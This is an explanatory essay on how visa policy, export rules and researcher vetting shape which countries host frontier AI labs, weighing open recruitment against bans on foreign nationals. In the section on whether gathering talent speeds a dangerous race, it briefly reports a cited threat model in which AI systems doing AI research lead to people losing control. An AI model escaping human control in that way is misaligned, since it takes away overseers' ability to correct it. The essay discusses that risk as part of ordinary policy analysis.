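# How Immigration Policy and Researcher Vetting Affect Which Countries Host Frontier AI

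## Researchers, visas and security checks: the basics

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few organisations, mostly companies in the United States and China, train these models, and the American ones hire researchers from all over the world. Governments influence this hiring when they grant or refuse visas, check the backgrounds of people who do sensitive work, or pay scientists to move. These decisions affect which countries develop strong AI industries and how easily one country can take another's technology.

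People who study the question disagree about how governments should use these powers. Some want the United States, where most of the argument takes place, to recruit researchers from anywhere and make it easy for them to stay. Others see foreign nationals in AI laboratories, especially Chinese nationals, as an espionage risk and would keep them out. A third group would let laboratories hire from any country and then vet employees according to what they can access. Much of the disagreement is about what the laboratories have that is worth stealing.

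### What a frontier lab has to protect

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains frontier AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are American-owned examples. Universities did much of the early AI research, but they now build few of the large models. Industry produced more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the Stanford University institute that publishes yearly statistics on AI.

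The most obvious thing to steal is the model itself. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well, and the lab stores them as an ordinary computer file. The largest models whose makers report a size have around a trillion weights. At one or two bytes each, they take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model without paying for the training and without any of the limits that the maker places on its customers. The lab still has its own file, so it may not notice the theft.

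A thief who steals only the weights gets one model, which newer ones will overtake within months. To build the next one, a rival needs the lab's algorithmic secrets. These include unpublished methods for training better models, such as how to prepare the data or spread the work over thousands of chips, and knowledge of which plausible ideas the lab tried and dropped. Labs used to publish much of this, but Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems. Securing the computers gives little protection, because such a secret may take only a few sentences to explain and staff can leave with it in their heads.

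The value of such methods is disputed, but the Chinese company DeepSeek offers some evidence. Kraus (2025) writes in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that DeepSeek's main advantage was arguably its staff, who devised algorithms that let its R1 model perform well on fairly modest computing resources. If that is right, good methods can partly replace chips, which makes them especially useful to a country short of chips.

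Practical know-how is the judgement people acquire by training large models and seeing what goes wrong. Nobody can copy it from a server. The US Commerce Department has long held that it passes between people who work together. The *Deemed Export FAQs* from its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, justify the review of foreign employees on the ground that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory. Companies pay heavily for this know-how. Kraus mentions nine-figure pay packages for top researchers and one reported offer from Meta that could have exceeded $1 billion over six years. Researchers who change employers can lawfully take their skill with them, and they can hardly avoid remembering some of their old lab's methods. This makes theft of know-how much harder to define or prove than theft of a file.

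### Visas, vetting and talent programmes

A visa determines who may enter a country and how long they may stay. In the United States, a foreign researcher often arrives on a student visa, works after graduating under Optional Practical Training (OPT), moves to an H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, and then gets a green card, which gives permanent residence. The officer who grants the visa does not decide which files the researcher may open at work.

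That second decision is made through vetting, which means checking a person's background, ties and conduct before and during access to sensitive work. An employer, a government or both together can do it. Just Security's legal commentary *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a graded version for AI labs. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists, while the few who could move raw model weights would face close scrutiny of matters such as foreign influence and money troubles. Companies in other industries already write such arrangements into technology control plans, their internal rules on who may see controlled technology. Vetting need not depend on nationality, since an insider, meaning someone with authorised access who steals, leaks or sabotages, may well be a citizen.

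Governments use talent programmes to offer researchers money, posts or easier visas if they move to the country or return home. China has one called Qiming, and over the past two years it has also introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Britain has a £54 million Global Talent Fund.

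In practice, governments combine these tools. The United States was already using visa restrictions and screening to keep sensitive technology from leaking abroad when it suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers in 2020. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of where leading researchers work, cites tighter visa rules and a better job market in China as likely reasons why more Chinese researchers now stay there. A visa refusal is a blunt security check because it keeps a person away from both a frontier model's weights and a university group that publishes all its work. Vetting by the lab itself can be narrower, but it depends on the lab doing it well.

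### Four meanings of "hosting"

A country can host frontier AI in four senses, and may do so in one of them and not in the others.

One is control, meaning where the company's owners and headquarters are, and so which government can most easily give it orders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to let any foreign person, anywhere, use two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, including for customers in Europe and Asia. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

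A country can also host frontier AI by having the data centres where models are trained, which need not be in the company's home country. BCG (2025), a consultancy, judged American cloud companies "virtually unconstrained" in building data centres abroad after the Trump administration repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion framework. The host country gets the construction work and has to supply the electricity. Its government has physical power over the machines, but hosting them does not by itself give the country people who know how to train a model.

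A lab's staff may live in yet another country. Google DeepMind began in London and belongs to an American company, and Fortune (2026) describes it as once the leading destination for many elite researchers, especially in Europe. Britain hosts a good part of Google DeepMind judging by where people work and meet, but much less judging by who can close it down.

Finally, a lab in California may be staffed largely by citizens of other countries. This usually makes no difference to the lab's output, but it affects which export rules apply to its employees, and some security officials worry that a foreign government could put pressure on a researcher who has family in that country.

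Which country appears to be ahead depends on which of these senses is used. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025 and China with 30. But Carnegie's count of authors at a leading AI conference that year found that 41% of top researchers worked in China and 34% in the United States. Policies also affect the four differently. When the United States refuses a researcher a visa, an American lab can sometimes hire them in an office abroad, so the country keeps control of the company but loses the researcher as a resident. Kraus raises the possibility that restrictions push companies to hire abroad in this way.

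### When showing code to a colleague counts as an export

A researcher's citizenship has direct legal consequences in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict sending certain technology abroad. The regulations also count some disclosures inside the United States as exports, which lawyers call deemed exports. The current text, the Bureau's *§ 734.13 Export*, covers the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States, but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs.

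Suppose an Indian engineer works at a company in San Francisco on an H-1B visa, and a colleague shows her source code that can't be sent to India without a licence. US law treats this as an export to India, even though the code never left the building, so the company needed a licence before the colleague showed it to her. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, letting a foreign person inspect an item counts as a release if the inspection reveals controlled source code or technology, and so does telling them about it aloud. Her visa lets her work at the company but doesn't authorise her to see the code. The company may still employ her without an export licence if it keeps her away from that code.

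The country that counts is the one where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, which may not be their country of birth. If the engineer had moved from India to Britain and become a permanent resident there before coming to California, the company would need a licence only if exporting the code to Britain required one, and it might well not.

Two limits on the deemed-export rule matter a great deal for AI. First, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published information and fundamental research, which roughly means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, so the rule restricts a company with trade secrets more than a university laboratory. Second, a company can usually share even a secret or valuable method with a foreign colleague without a licence, unless the method is on the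 Commerce Department's control list or some special restriction applies. The rule therefore protects some of what a frontier lab would like to keep from its rivals, but perhaps not the most valuable part, such as its best training method.

AI models also complicate the rule because, as Just Security points out, their output can itself be controlled technology. Suppose a lab asks our engineer to test whether an unreleased model will help with chemical weapons, and it does. Its answer has released controlled information to a foreign person, even though no colleague showed her anything and the information may not have existed in any file. Older industries can log who opened which document. For AI labs, Just Security recommends logging what employees type into internal models and what the models return.

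When a lab does need a licence, it must apply for each person separately and keep that person off the controlled work while the application is pending. Some exceptions spare nationals of partner countries this process, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

### Foreign persons and foreign nationals

The term "foreign person" is narrower than it sounds. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, an individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder) or a protected individual. Protected individuals include refugees and people with asylum who meet certain conditions. Foreign companies and governments are also foreign persons. If the Indian engineer had a green card, her colleague could show her the code as freely as if she were a US citizen.

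In ordinary usage, a foreign national is anyone in a country who is not its citizen, including green-card holders. The regulations treat "foreign national" and "foreign person" as synonyms. It is better to keep the terms separate, because a policy that bars foreign nationals from a lab would exclude many people, such as green-card holders, whom a policy barring foreign persons would not.

The line between the two groups is also an odd one to draw if the aim is to prevent espionage, because getting a green card doesn't change a researcher's friends, relatives or debts. The United States limits how many green cards each country's nationals can receive in a year, so Indian and Chinese applicants can remain foreign persons for years after a colleague from a smaller country has stopped being one.

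### How many of the researchers come from abroad

The figure writers on this subject quote most often is that 70% of top AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. It comes from a July 2023 brief by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Using papers from 2010 to 2021, CSET combined the 100 most-published AI researchers in the United States, the 100 most-cited and the 100 with the highest h-index (a measure that combines number of papers with citations), which came to 217 people without duplicates. Of the researchers born or educated abroad, 50 were from China and 14 from India, and 87% were still at an American institution in September 2022.

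This is good evidence about eminent scientists but rather weak for frontier labs. About 74% of the 217 held university posts when they published the work, and most were late in their careers or retired. Staff at today's frontier labs are presumably much younger.

Newer data from the Carnegie study suggest that about two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States took their first degrees abroad. The study followed more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the researchers enter their own career histories on the conference's submission platform. Carnegie assigns people to the country of their first degree. By that measure, 13% of the researchers came from the United States and 89% of those stayed, so Americans by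 education who worked there made up 0.13 × 0.89 ≈ 0.12 of the whole group. That is about a third of the 34% of all researchers who worked in the United States. An earlier study by the think tank MacroPolo, whose method Carnegie kept, gives a similar picture for 2022. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* reports that 37% of top researchers in the United States that year had American first degrees and 38% had Chinese ones. Carnegie finds that the Chinese share has since risen by four percentage points.

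The two-thirds and 70% figures are close, but they measure different things, and neither counts foreign nationals. Someone who came from Beijing for a doctorate in 1995 and became a citizen in 2008 would be in both figures if eminent enough, though visa and export rules for foreign nationals no longer apply to them. For figures on legal status, we have to look earlier in researchers' careers. *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* (Arnold, Heston and colleagues, 2019) found that 62% of doctoral students in American computer science, information science and computer engineering programmes in 2017 were non-resident aliens, a group that excludes green-card holders. Many of those students will have graduated by now, and some will have green cards.

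Just Security notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs have recruited heavily from abroad, but that company-level numbers are not available. Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which found that 25 of the 42 American companies on a Forbes list of leading AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder. As far as the public record goes, only a frontier lab itself could say how many of its people would lose access to its models under a rule against foreign persons.

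## The case for recruiting researchers from every country

A rule barring foreign persons from OpenAI's models would cut off about half of the company's research team. Katrina Mulligan, its director of national security partnerships, told a conference that "roughly half" of the team "aren't U.S. persons", according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people who hold security clearances. Mulligan said the mix of outlooks makes the work both powerful and complicated. She said export controls matter, but America's advantage "has always been creativity, openness, and speed".

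People who favour open recruitment think foreign researchers are the best means the United States has of competing with China. Neufeld (2025) makes the fullest case in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, a paper for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group. He writes that the United States has 4% of the world's people, about a quarter as many as China, but can "augment its own citizens with the best and brightest from anywhere".

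The argument depends on four claims. The first is that only a small number of people can do the research that improves frontier models. The second is that they achieve more when they work close to one another. The third is that when a researcher joins an American lab, Chinese labs lose the chance to employ them. The fourth is that a government can supervise labs in its own jurisdiction far more easily than labs abroad, so the most capable labs should be where a government can supervise them. Few writers make all four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

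### Scarce people who work better together

Companies behave as if the best researchers are scarce. Besides the enormous pay packages, Kraus points to investors who put billions into start-ups that employed famous researchers but had shown the public almost no work. Six of the eight researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from outside the United States.

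Bidding wars reflect what companies believe, and companies can be wrong. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Neufeld directs immigration policy, has a broader measure. Between 2015 and 2019, American employment of computer research scientists grew by 73% and their average wage by 27%, four times as fast as wages nationally. Demand was evidently growing faster than supply. But those figures cover a whole occupation, so they support the case for more scientists better than the claim that a few hundred of them decide who leads.

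Kraus's example of clustering is Silicon Valley, where the foreign-born share of people designing new computer technology rose from about 15% in 1980 to around 70% in the late 2000s. In other American technology hubs, it rose from about 6% to 30%. Kraus concedes that this is only a correlation, and immigrants may well have gone where the industry was already booming.

Neufeld cites better evidence from a 2023 study in which Agarwal and colleagues compared young mathematicians who emigrated. Those who went to the United States were two to three times as productive as equally able ones who went to Canada. The two groups may have differed in ways the measure of ability missed, and the result may not apply to AI research, which, unlike mathematics, depends on data centres. But if a similar gap exists in AI, a researcher who is refused an American visa will produce less elsewhere, and some of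 their work will never be done.

### Recruits a rival doesn't get

Advocates often cite Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer who studied at Caltech and MIT, could not get a green card and went home. His invention, polar codes, became part of the 5G mobile standard, and the Chinese company Huawei built on his work. Burke (2024), in *National Security AI Entrepreneur Visa*, a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt as saying that Huawei holds over two-thirds of the related patents. Neufeld concludes that American immigration policy "exported 5G to Shenzhen".

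I don't think the example carries that much weight.

Arikan went to Turkey, not China, and published polar codes in an academic journal, so Huawei's engineers could have read about them even if he had stayed in Massachusetts. An American employer might have developed the idea first, but nobody can know. Keeping a researcher from joining a rival matters more when the knowledge is secret or hard to write down, as much of the knowledge in frontier labs now is.

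IFP's proposed "Project Paperclip 2.0", named after the programme that brought German scientists to America after the Second World War, would have the Defense Department look for people worth poaching from Chinese AI labs. With each successful recruitment, an American lab would gain a researcher and a Chinese lab would lose one. The effect is smaller if the Chinese lab can easily replace them, which is more likely if China has many researchers of similar ability. Kraus cites Hoover Institution research which found that, by some citation measures, DeepSeek's core contributors were comparable to OpenAI's researchers.

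### Supervision at home

People who rely on the claim about oversight discuss it less than their other claims. Burke gives it half a sentence, writing that AI leadership would let America "set standards and control the development" of the technology. The June 2026 order to Anthropic supports the claim better, because one letter was enough to take two models out of use.

That power came from the company being American, though, not from where its researchers lived. Immigration affects oversight mainly in the longer run, because researchers who can't settle in the United States may join or found labs that the US government has no authority over. The power to stop a lab is also useful for safety only if officials know when to use it.

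### What the advocates would change

IFP addressed its 11 recommendations to the administration, which cannot raise the number of green cards by itself. Five would speed up existing procedures:

- add AI jobs to Schedule A, a list of shortage occupations whose workers face less green-card paperwork;
- let companies sponsor exceptional scientists on the strength of their own competitive search, as universities can for teaching staff;
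- let researchers renew visas without leaving the country;
- offer faster processing to foreign entrepreneurs;
- use AI to help officials handle applications.

Another three proposals would make the country more attractive. Holders of the O-1, the uncapped visa for people of extraordinary ability, could say openly that they hope to stay, and their spouses could work. The government would also issue more than 300,000 green cards that went unused in earlier years. The remaining three proposals concern security. Besides Project Paperclip 2.0, IFP wants the Defense Department to use all 100 visas set aside for its research partnerships, up from about 30% now, and wants clear guidance on how the deemed-export rule applies to immigrants who invent controlled technology.

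Neufeld asks Congress for more. He would exempt people with doctorates in science and engineering from the green-card caps, along with anyone whose job offer exceeds a threshold such as $200,000. Other green cards would go to applicants who score the most points for factors such as salary and education, and government scouts would look for promising people such as science olympiad winners. He rejects two popular ideas. Giving a green card with every diploma would encourage colleges that sell immigration rather than education. Abolishing the limits on each country's share without raising the total would lengthen the projected 2030 wait in one main category from one year to 37 years for most nationalities.

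Neufeld would also replace the H-1B lottery with selection by pay. *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), another think tank, estimates how this would affect AI. It counted about 1,000 AI workers among those approved for H-1Bs in fiscal year 2024, then reconstructed the pool of applicants by repeatedly sampling the lottery winners and ranked that pool by wage. Under this ranking, the number of AI workers rose to 3,330. Because the total number of visas stays the same, the extra 2,300 or so would displace people in other fields. The count covers anyone with an AI job title or a technical job at a small AI company, so it doesn't show how many could work at the frontier.

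Burke's narrower proposal is a ten-year pilot visa for founders of AI companies. They would have to come from friendly countries, have raised substantial money from American investors, hire at least five Americans in the first year and live in an Opportunity Zone, an area the government classes as economically distressed. These conditions make the visa easier to defend politically, but they fit poorly with the rest of the argument. Burke wants to move founders away from the established hubs, where clustering is supposed to make them most productive, and a visa for friendly countries would presumably not draw researchers from China.

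*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a national security case for reliable immigration routes specifically for AI scientists, which Congress and the administration could treat separately from border policy. It cites a survey in which 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties.

They also want labs to vet staff thoroughly and give access to model weights only to those who need it. But they aim to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, not a rival superpower's best spies. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, they write, and removing them would be "self-destructive". IFP goes further in its 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for data centres that can withstand routine attacks from the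 most capable state hackers, with government help in screening personnel. So advocates of open recruitment disagree about how much theft by China they could accept.

### Does gathering talent speed up a dangerous race?

Some people who fear advanced AI would rather the field's best researchers did not gather in any one country. The evidence that advocates of recruitment cite strengthens this objection. If a researcher leaves a Chinese lab for a Californian one and gets twice as much done there, the American lead grows, but the most capable models also arrive sooner, because the leading labs build them first.

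Hendrycks and colleagues explain why that could be dangerous. If AI systems did all AI research, even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year, and people might lose control of the result. Officials afraid of falling behind might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control. For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues note that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They also expect rivals to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance.

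One reply is that these researchers will work somewhere anyway. Kraus writes that the question is "where those people should live and work". This is a good answer to the claim that visa refusals would shrink the field, but not to the point about productivity. If researchers are two or three times as productive in America, keeping them out would slow AI somewhat.

Another reply is that a country with a lead has time to be careful. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, estimated the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He also warned against protecting that lead at the expense of safety. Six months would allow for a good deal of testing, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that safety work uses computing power that could otherwise speed up development.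 A leader that fears losing its lead therefore has a reason to skimp on safety work.

The US and Chinese governments could also agree to slow frontier AI development together. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss this. Ordinary visas would be compatible with such an agreement, but poaching staff from Chinese labs for American defence work would make it harder to reach.

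The objection therefore counts most against Project Paperclip 2.0 and least against easier visas for people already in the country. EIG finds that nearly four in five new H-1B holders working in AI studied at American universities. Most of them would probably work in AI wherever they lived, and letting them stay is unlikely to alarm Beijing much. None of these proposals gives priority to AI safety researchers, though doing so would be an obvious way to meet the objection.

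### Training people who then work for rivals

Another worry is that an open country educates its competitors. Neufeld reports that only 37% of the international students who graduated from American universities between 2012 and 2021 still lived in the United States in 2023. For those with doctorates, who matter most to frontier labs, the figure was 80%, although older studies that followed science and engineering graduates for ten years found a rate nearer 70%.

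Advocates reply that many leave because the rules push them out. Neufeld cites a 2018 study by Pooja Khosla in which each extra year of waiting for a green card cut the share of new doctoral graduates who stayed by more than five percentage points. The effect can't continue at that rate for the longest queues, which run to decades, but it suggests that shorter waits would keep more people. IFP cites a less encouraging survey of people with AI doctorates, in which a third of those who had left the United States said immigration constraints were highly relevant to their decision. That is a large share, but the other two-thirds might have left anyway. Not everyone who leaves goes to a rival country. *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* (Wang and Turner Lee, 2025) notes that Canada attracted nearly 40,000 foreign-born graduates of American universities between 2017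 and 2021.

The worry is more serious for someone who leaves after five years in a frontier lab than for a new graduate. The graduate takes home skills that a good university elsewhere could also have taught, while the lab employee may know which unpublished methods work. Kraus answers that China is already close behind, so there is a limit to what it can gain by copying. If so, American labs lose less when researchers leave, but China also loses less when those labs recruit its researchers.

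### What would have to be true

Open recruitment can affect which country leads only if a shortage of able researchers is holding labs back. If a company with enough chips and money could reach the frontier with local hires, moving researchers between countries would change little.

The case for recruiting from every country also depends on visa rules affecting where researchers go. Better pay or family ties may matter more to many of them, and more Chinese researchers now stay in China. If visa rules have little effect, easier green cards would mostly benefit people who would have stayed in America anyway, and American labs would gain little.

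For recruiting from every country to make sense, recruits' contributions must be worth more than the secrets some of them take to a rival. That depends partly on whether labs can limit their most valuable secrets to a small group without making everyone else's work impossible. The claim that recruiting deprives a rival of talent also assumes that China struggles to replace the people it loses. If China can replace them easily, the United States may still gain from recruiting them, but only through the work they do there.

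The safety argument for recruitment depends on the American government using its authority over the labs to make them more careful. If the government uses that authority only to keep the labs ahead of China, gathering the best researchers in America would mainly bring more powerful models sooner.

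## The case for restricting foreign nationals

Many people who want restrictions think a single theft of secrets could harm the United States more than years of good work by foreign researchers had helped it. They therefore reject the way advocates of open recruitment weigh what foreign researchers contribute against the secrets a few of them may take. Others, who hardly mention spies, think employers use visas to avoid training or paying Americans. Politicians sometimes make both complaints at once, but the two rest on different facts and would justify different rules.

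### A theft nobody can reverse

A lab can replace an employee who leaves, but it can't undo the copying of a file. In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about this danger, saying that stealing model weights is more like stealing a finished product than a blueprint. The Office of Senator Jim Banks published the letter in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

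In *Situational Awareness*, an influential essay, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) feared that China could steal a future model able to do AI research by itself, run many copies of it to build the next model, and wipe out the American lead. He thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China because newer models would soon overtake it. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making systems that can do AI research safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none.

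Aschenbrenner considered algorithmic secrets the more urgent problem. He predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Outsiders can hardly check whether this happened. He also expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) puts the actual gap at about seven months. It is testimony to a House committee from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda.

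We would expect a short lead if secrets were leaking, but also if Chinese researchers were simply good at their jobs. Mahmood attributes it mostly to distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival model's answers. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those accounts belonged to customers, so no rule about employees would have stopped them.

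Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including staff of leading labs, for *America's Superintelligence Project*. Researchers told them that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. As evidence, Harris and Harris cite DeepSeek's V3 model, which achieved a gain of that size with three fairly simple techniques. But a Chinese company used those techniques and then published them, so the example also suggests that China can make such advances without spies.

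### Pressure on people who mean no harm

A researcher may join a lab with no intention of stealing anything and come under pressure years later. The security argument focuses on foreign nationals because a government can more easily exert such pressure on people whose relatives and property are within its reach.

Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that the Chinese authorities put pressure on people in the United States, starting with small punishments such as limiting a relative's healthcare or career. If that fails, they may confiscate property, imprison relatives or intimidate the person on American soil. One former official said that a power cut at Berkeley left Chinese students panicking because they could not make a scheduled check-in and feared that a mother's insulin might not arrive. Harris and Harris heard this story at third hand, from a dormitory assistant by way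 of counterintelligence staff, and much of their other evidence is also anonymous. A former intelligence official told them that unpublished Google research had reached university students in China, but Harris and Harris don't explain how.

Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, describes similar methods. He is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, a non-partisan organisation that works against economic espionage. Lyons calls Chinese nationals "often the first victims" and also describes exit bans, which stop people from leaving China. A researcher who flies home for a funeral might have to bargain for permission to return to work abroad.

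Nobody has published a count of lab employees whom China has pressed in this way, so the size of the risk is unclear. Money may matter more than threats. Lyons testified that Chinese talent programmes offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, plus housing and company shares. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, pitched the stolen designs to investors in China. Unlike threats to relatives, money can tempt people of any nationality, and one of Lyons's examples of a paid recruit is Charles Lieber, an American chemist.

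### What China's intelligence law compels

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 appears to turn such pressure into a legal duty. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies "request relevant organs, organisations, and citizens provide necessary support, assistance, and cooperation", in the translation given by the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. Article 7 obliges citizens to give this help.

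American politicians usually read the law broadly. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton told the energy secretary that it binds every Chinese citizen wherever they live (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026). Lyons testified that citizens who refuse to cooperate face prison. Mahmood concludes that Chinese researchers in American labs have "little choice but to comply".

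The law is less clear. Article 7 asks for help "in accordance with law", and in 2019 China's premier, Li Keqiang, denied that the government asked Chinese companies to spy on other countries. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the authorities may detain or prosecute people who "obstruct" intelligence work. But the law doesn't define obstruction or distinguish it from merely failing to help, so people who decline can't know whether they have committed an offence until an official decides. For a researcher who fears punishment, this uncertainty is not much better than an explicit duty to spy.

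For a researcher living in California, the wording of Article 7 probably matters less than whether China can reach their family and assets. Someone whose parents and savings are in Shanghai is vulnerable however the article is read, while someone whose whole family has emigrated can refuse to cooperate fairly safely, as long as they don't go back. The law may have done more to change how other countries treat Chinese citizens. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, argues that the countries China spies on responded by scrutinising all Chinese citizens.

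### What an employer can't see

Even a careful lab would struggle to notice that someone was under pressure. According to Lyons, recruits don't have to disclose that they belong to a foreign talent programme, so a company can't know that its new engineer draws a second salary from one with links to the Chinese military. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, gives candidates the right to a copy of certain background reports. Lyons says this in effect prevents companies from running counterintelligence checks, because they can hardly share the results with the person they are checking. Harris and Harris found that the intelligence agencies were not regularly briefing labs on the threats they faced.

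The government can learn more about a researcher than a company can, but perhaps not enough. Harris and Harris were told that the ordinary Top Secret clearance process is slow and doesn't necessarily use all the information the government already holds. At a House hearing in July 2026, H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away after 2001. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds that the White House had told security agencies to help protect AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had created for quantum research. Supporters of a ban can therefore argue that neither the employer nor the state can reliably tell which researchers are under pressure.

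### Who actually wants a ban

The writers who describe the threat most vividly don't propose a ban.

Aschenbrenner's chapter on locking down the labs calls for researchers to hold security clearances, work in secure rooms, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. It doesn't propose excluding foreign staff, but a clearance requirement could come close to doing so, because the US government ordinarily clears only its own citizens. To avoid this, Harris and Harris would expand a scheme that gives selected foreigners limited access to classified work. Lyons would punish the organisations that recruit insiders and offer protection to Chinese researchers who report coercion. Mahmood asks for minimum security standards at all large AI developers.

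Some Trump administration officials floated barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, according to Just Security's summary of The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. Industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order. The officials published no text, so it isn't clear whether green-card holders would have lost access too.

The best public argument for a ban by nationality concerns the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which are central to the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme to speed up science with AI. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese nationals from all of the laboratories' sites, technology and information (*Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting green-card holders, had received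 approval for access in fiscal year 2024.

Cotton also backs the GATE Act, a bill that would extend the bar to Russians, Iranians, North Koreans and Cubans. The energy secretary could grant a waiver when the benefits of admitting someone outweighed the risks, and Congress would hear of each waiver within 30 days, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). Congress could write a similar rule for frontier labs. The arms-export regulations already provide a precedent. Just Security notes that the policy is to deny licences that would give Chinese nationals access to controlled military data.

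### Is nationality a useful guide to risk?

Critics of such proposals usually reply that citizenship is a weak predictor of whether someone will steal. Most Chinese researchers never will, and citizenship doesn't show whether a person is in debt, aggrieved or greedy. Just Security recommends that agencies look at a person's contacts and conduct instead.

The senators give three reasons checking individuals is not enough. So many Chinese nationals come to the national laboratories that the department can't vet them all properly. China hides people's links to the Communist Party. Someone with no such links can still be forced to hand over what they learn.

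Their first reason is weak for a frontier lab. Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough, and the government could surely vet that many thoroughly. The third reason is much stronger. Vetting can establish what a person has done and whom they know, but an honest person who passes every check may still give in to pressure when the police visit their parents.

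Vetting could account for the risk of coercion by asking where a researcher's close relatives live. A lab that refused access to everyone with parents in China would exclude many of the people a nationality ban would. It would also exclude some ethnic Chinese who are US citizens, whom the ban would miss even though Harris and Harris report that China puts pressure on this group. The coercion argument is about family and property in China, and nationality is an easy but inaccurate way to find out who has them.

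A supporter of the ban can answer that even if nationality is an inaccurate guide to risk, it is worth using when a single leak would be disastrous. In an invented example, 100 people can reach a lab's most valuable secrets. Thirty are nationals of a country that puts pressure on its citizens abroad, and each has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year. The other 70 each have a 0.5% chance. If the chances are independent, the lab has about a 62% chance of at least one leak that year. Replacing the 30 with lower-risk people cuts this to 39%. Limiting access to 20 people instead, with the same mix of nationalities, cuts it to 17%. Doing both cuts it to about 10%.

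A ban could reduce the risk considerably if foreign nationals were four times as likely to leak, but nobody knows whether they are. Even then, it would reduce the risk less than giving fewer people access, and a lab that had already done that would gain only a little more from a ban.

A ban on foreign nationals could also deprive labs of much of their research staff. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were foreign-born and that "a pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States would do better to advance at 90% speed and keep its secrets than at full speed and lose them all. But he was defending the friction that security measures cause, and losing a large part of the research staff could slow a lab by far more than 10%. A sudden ban would also put people out of work while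 they still remembered the lab's methods. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese company could offer such a person $100 million, and someone who had just lost their job to a ban would be more tempted to accept. A ban that applied only to new hires would avoid this problem, but it would leave the existing risk in place.

### Jobs and wages

The other argument for restriction is that employers use foreign workers to replace Americans at lower pay, a concern separate from theft. President Trump made this accusation in his September 2025 proclamation on the H-1B visa, which introduced a $100,000 fee that a judge later blocked.

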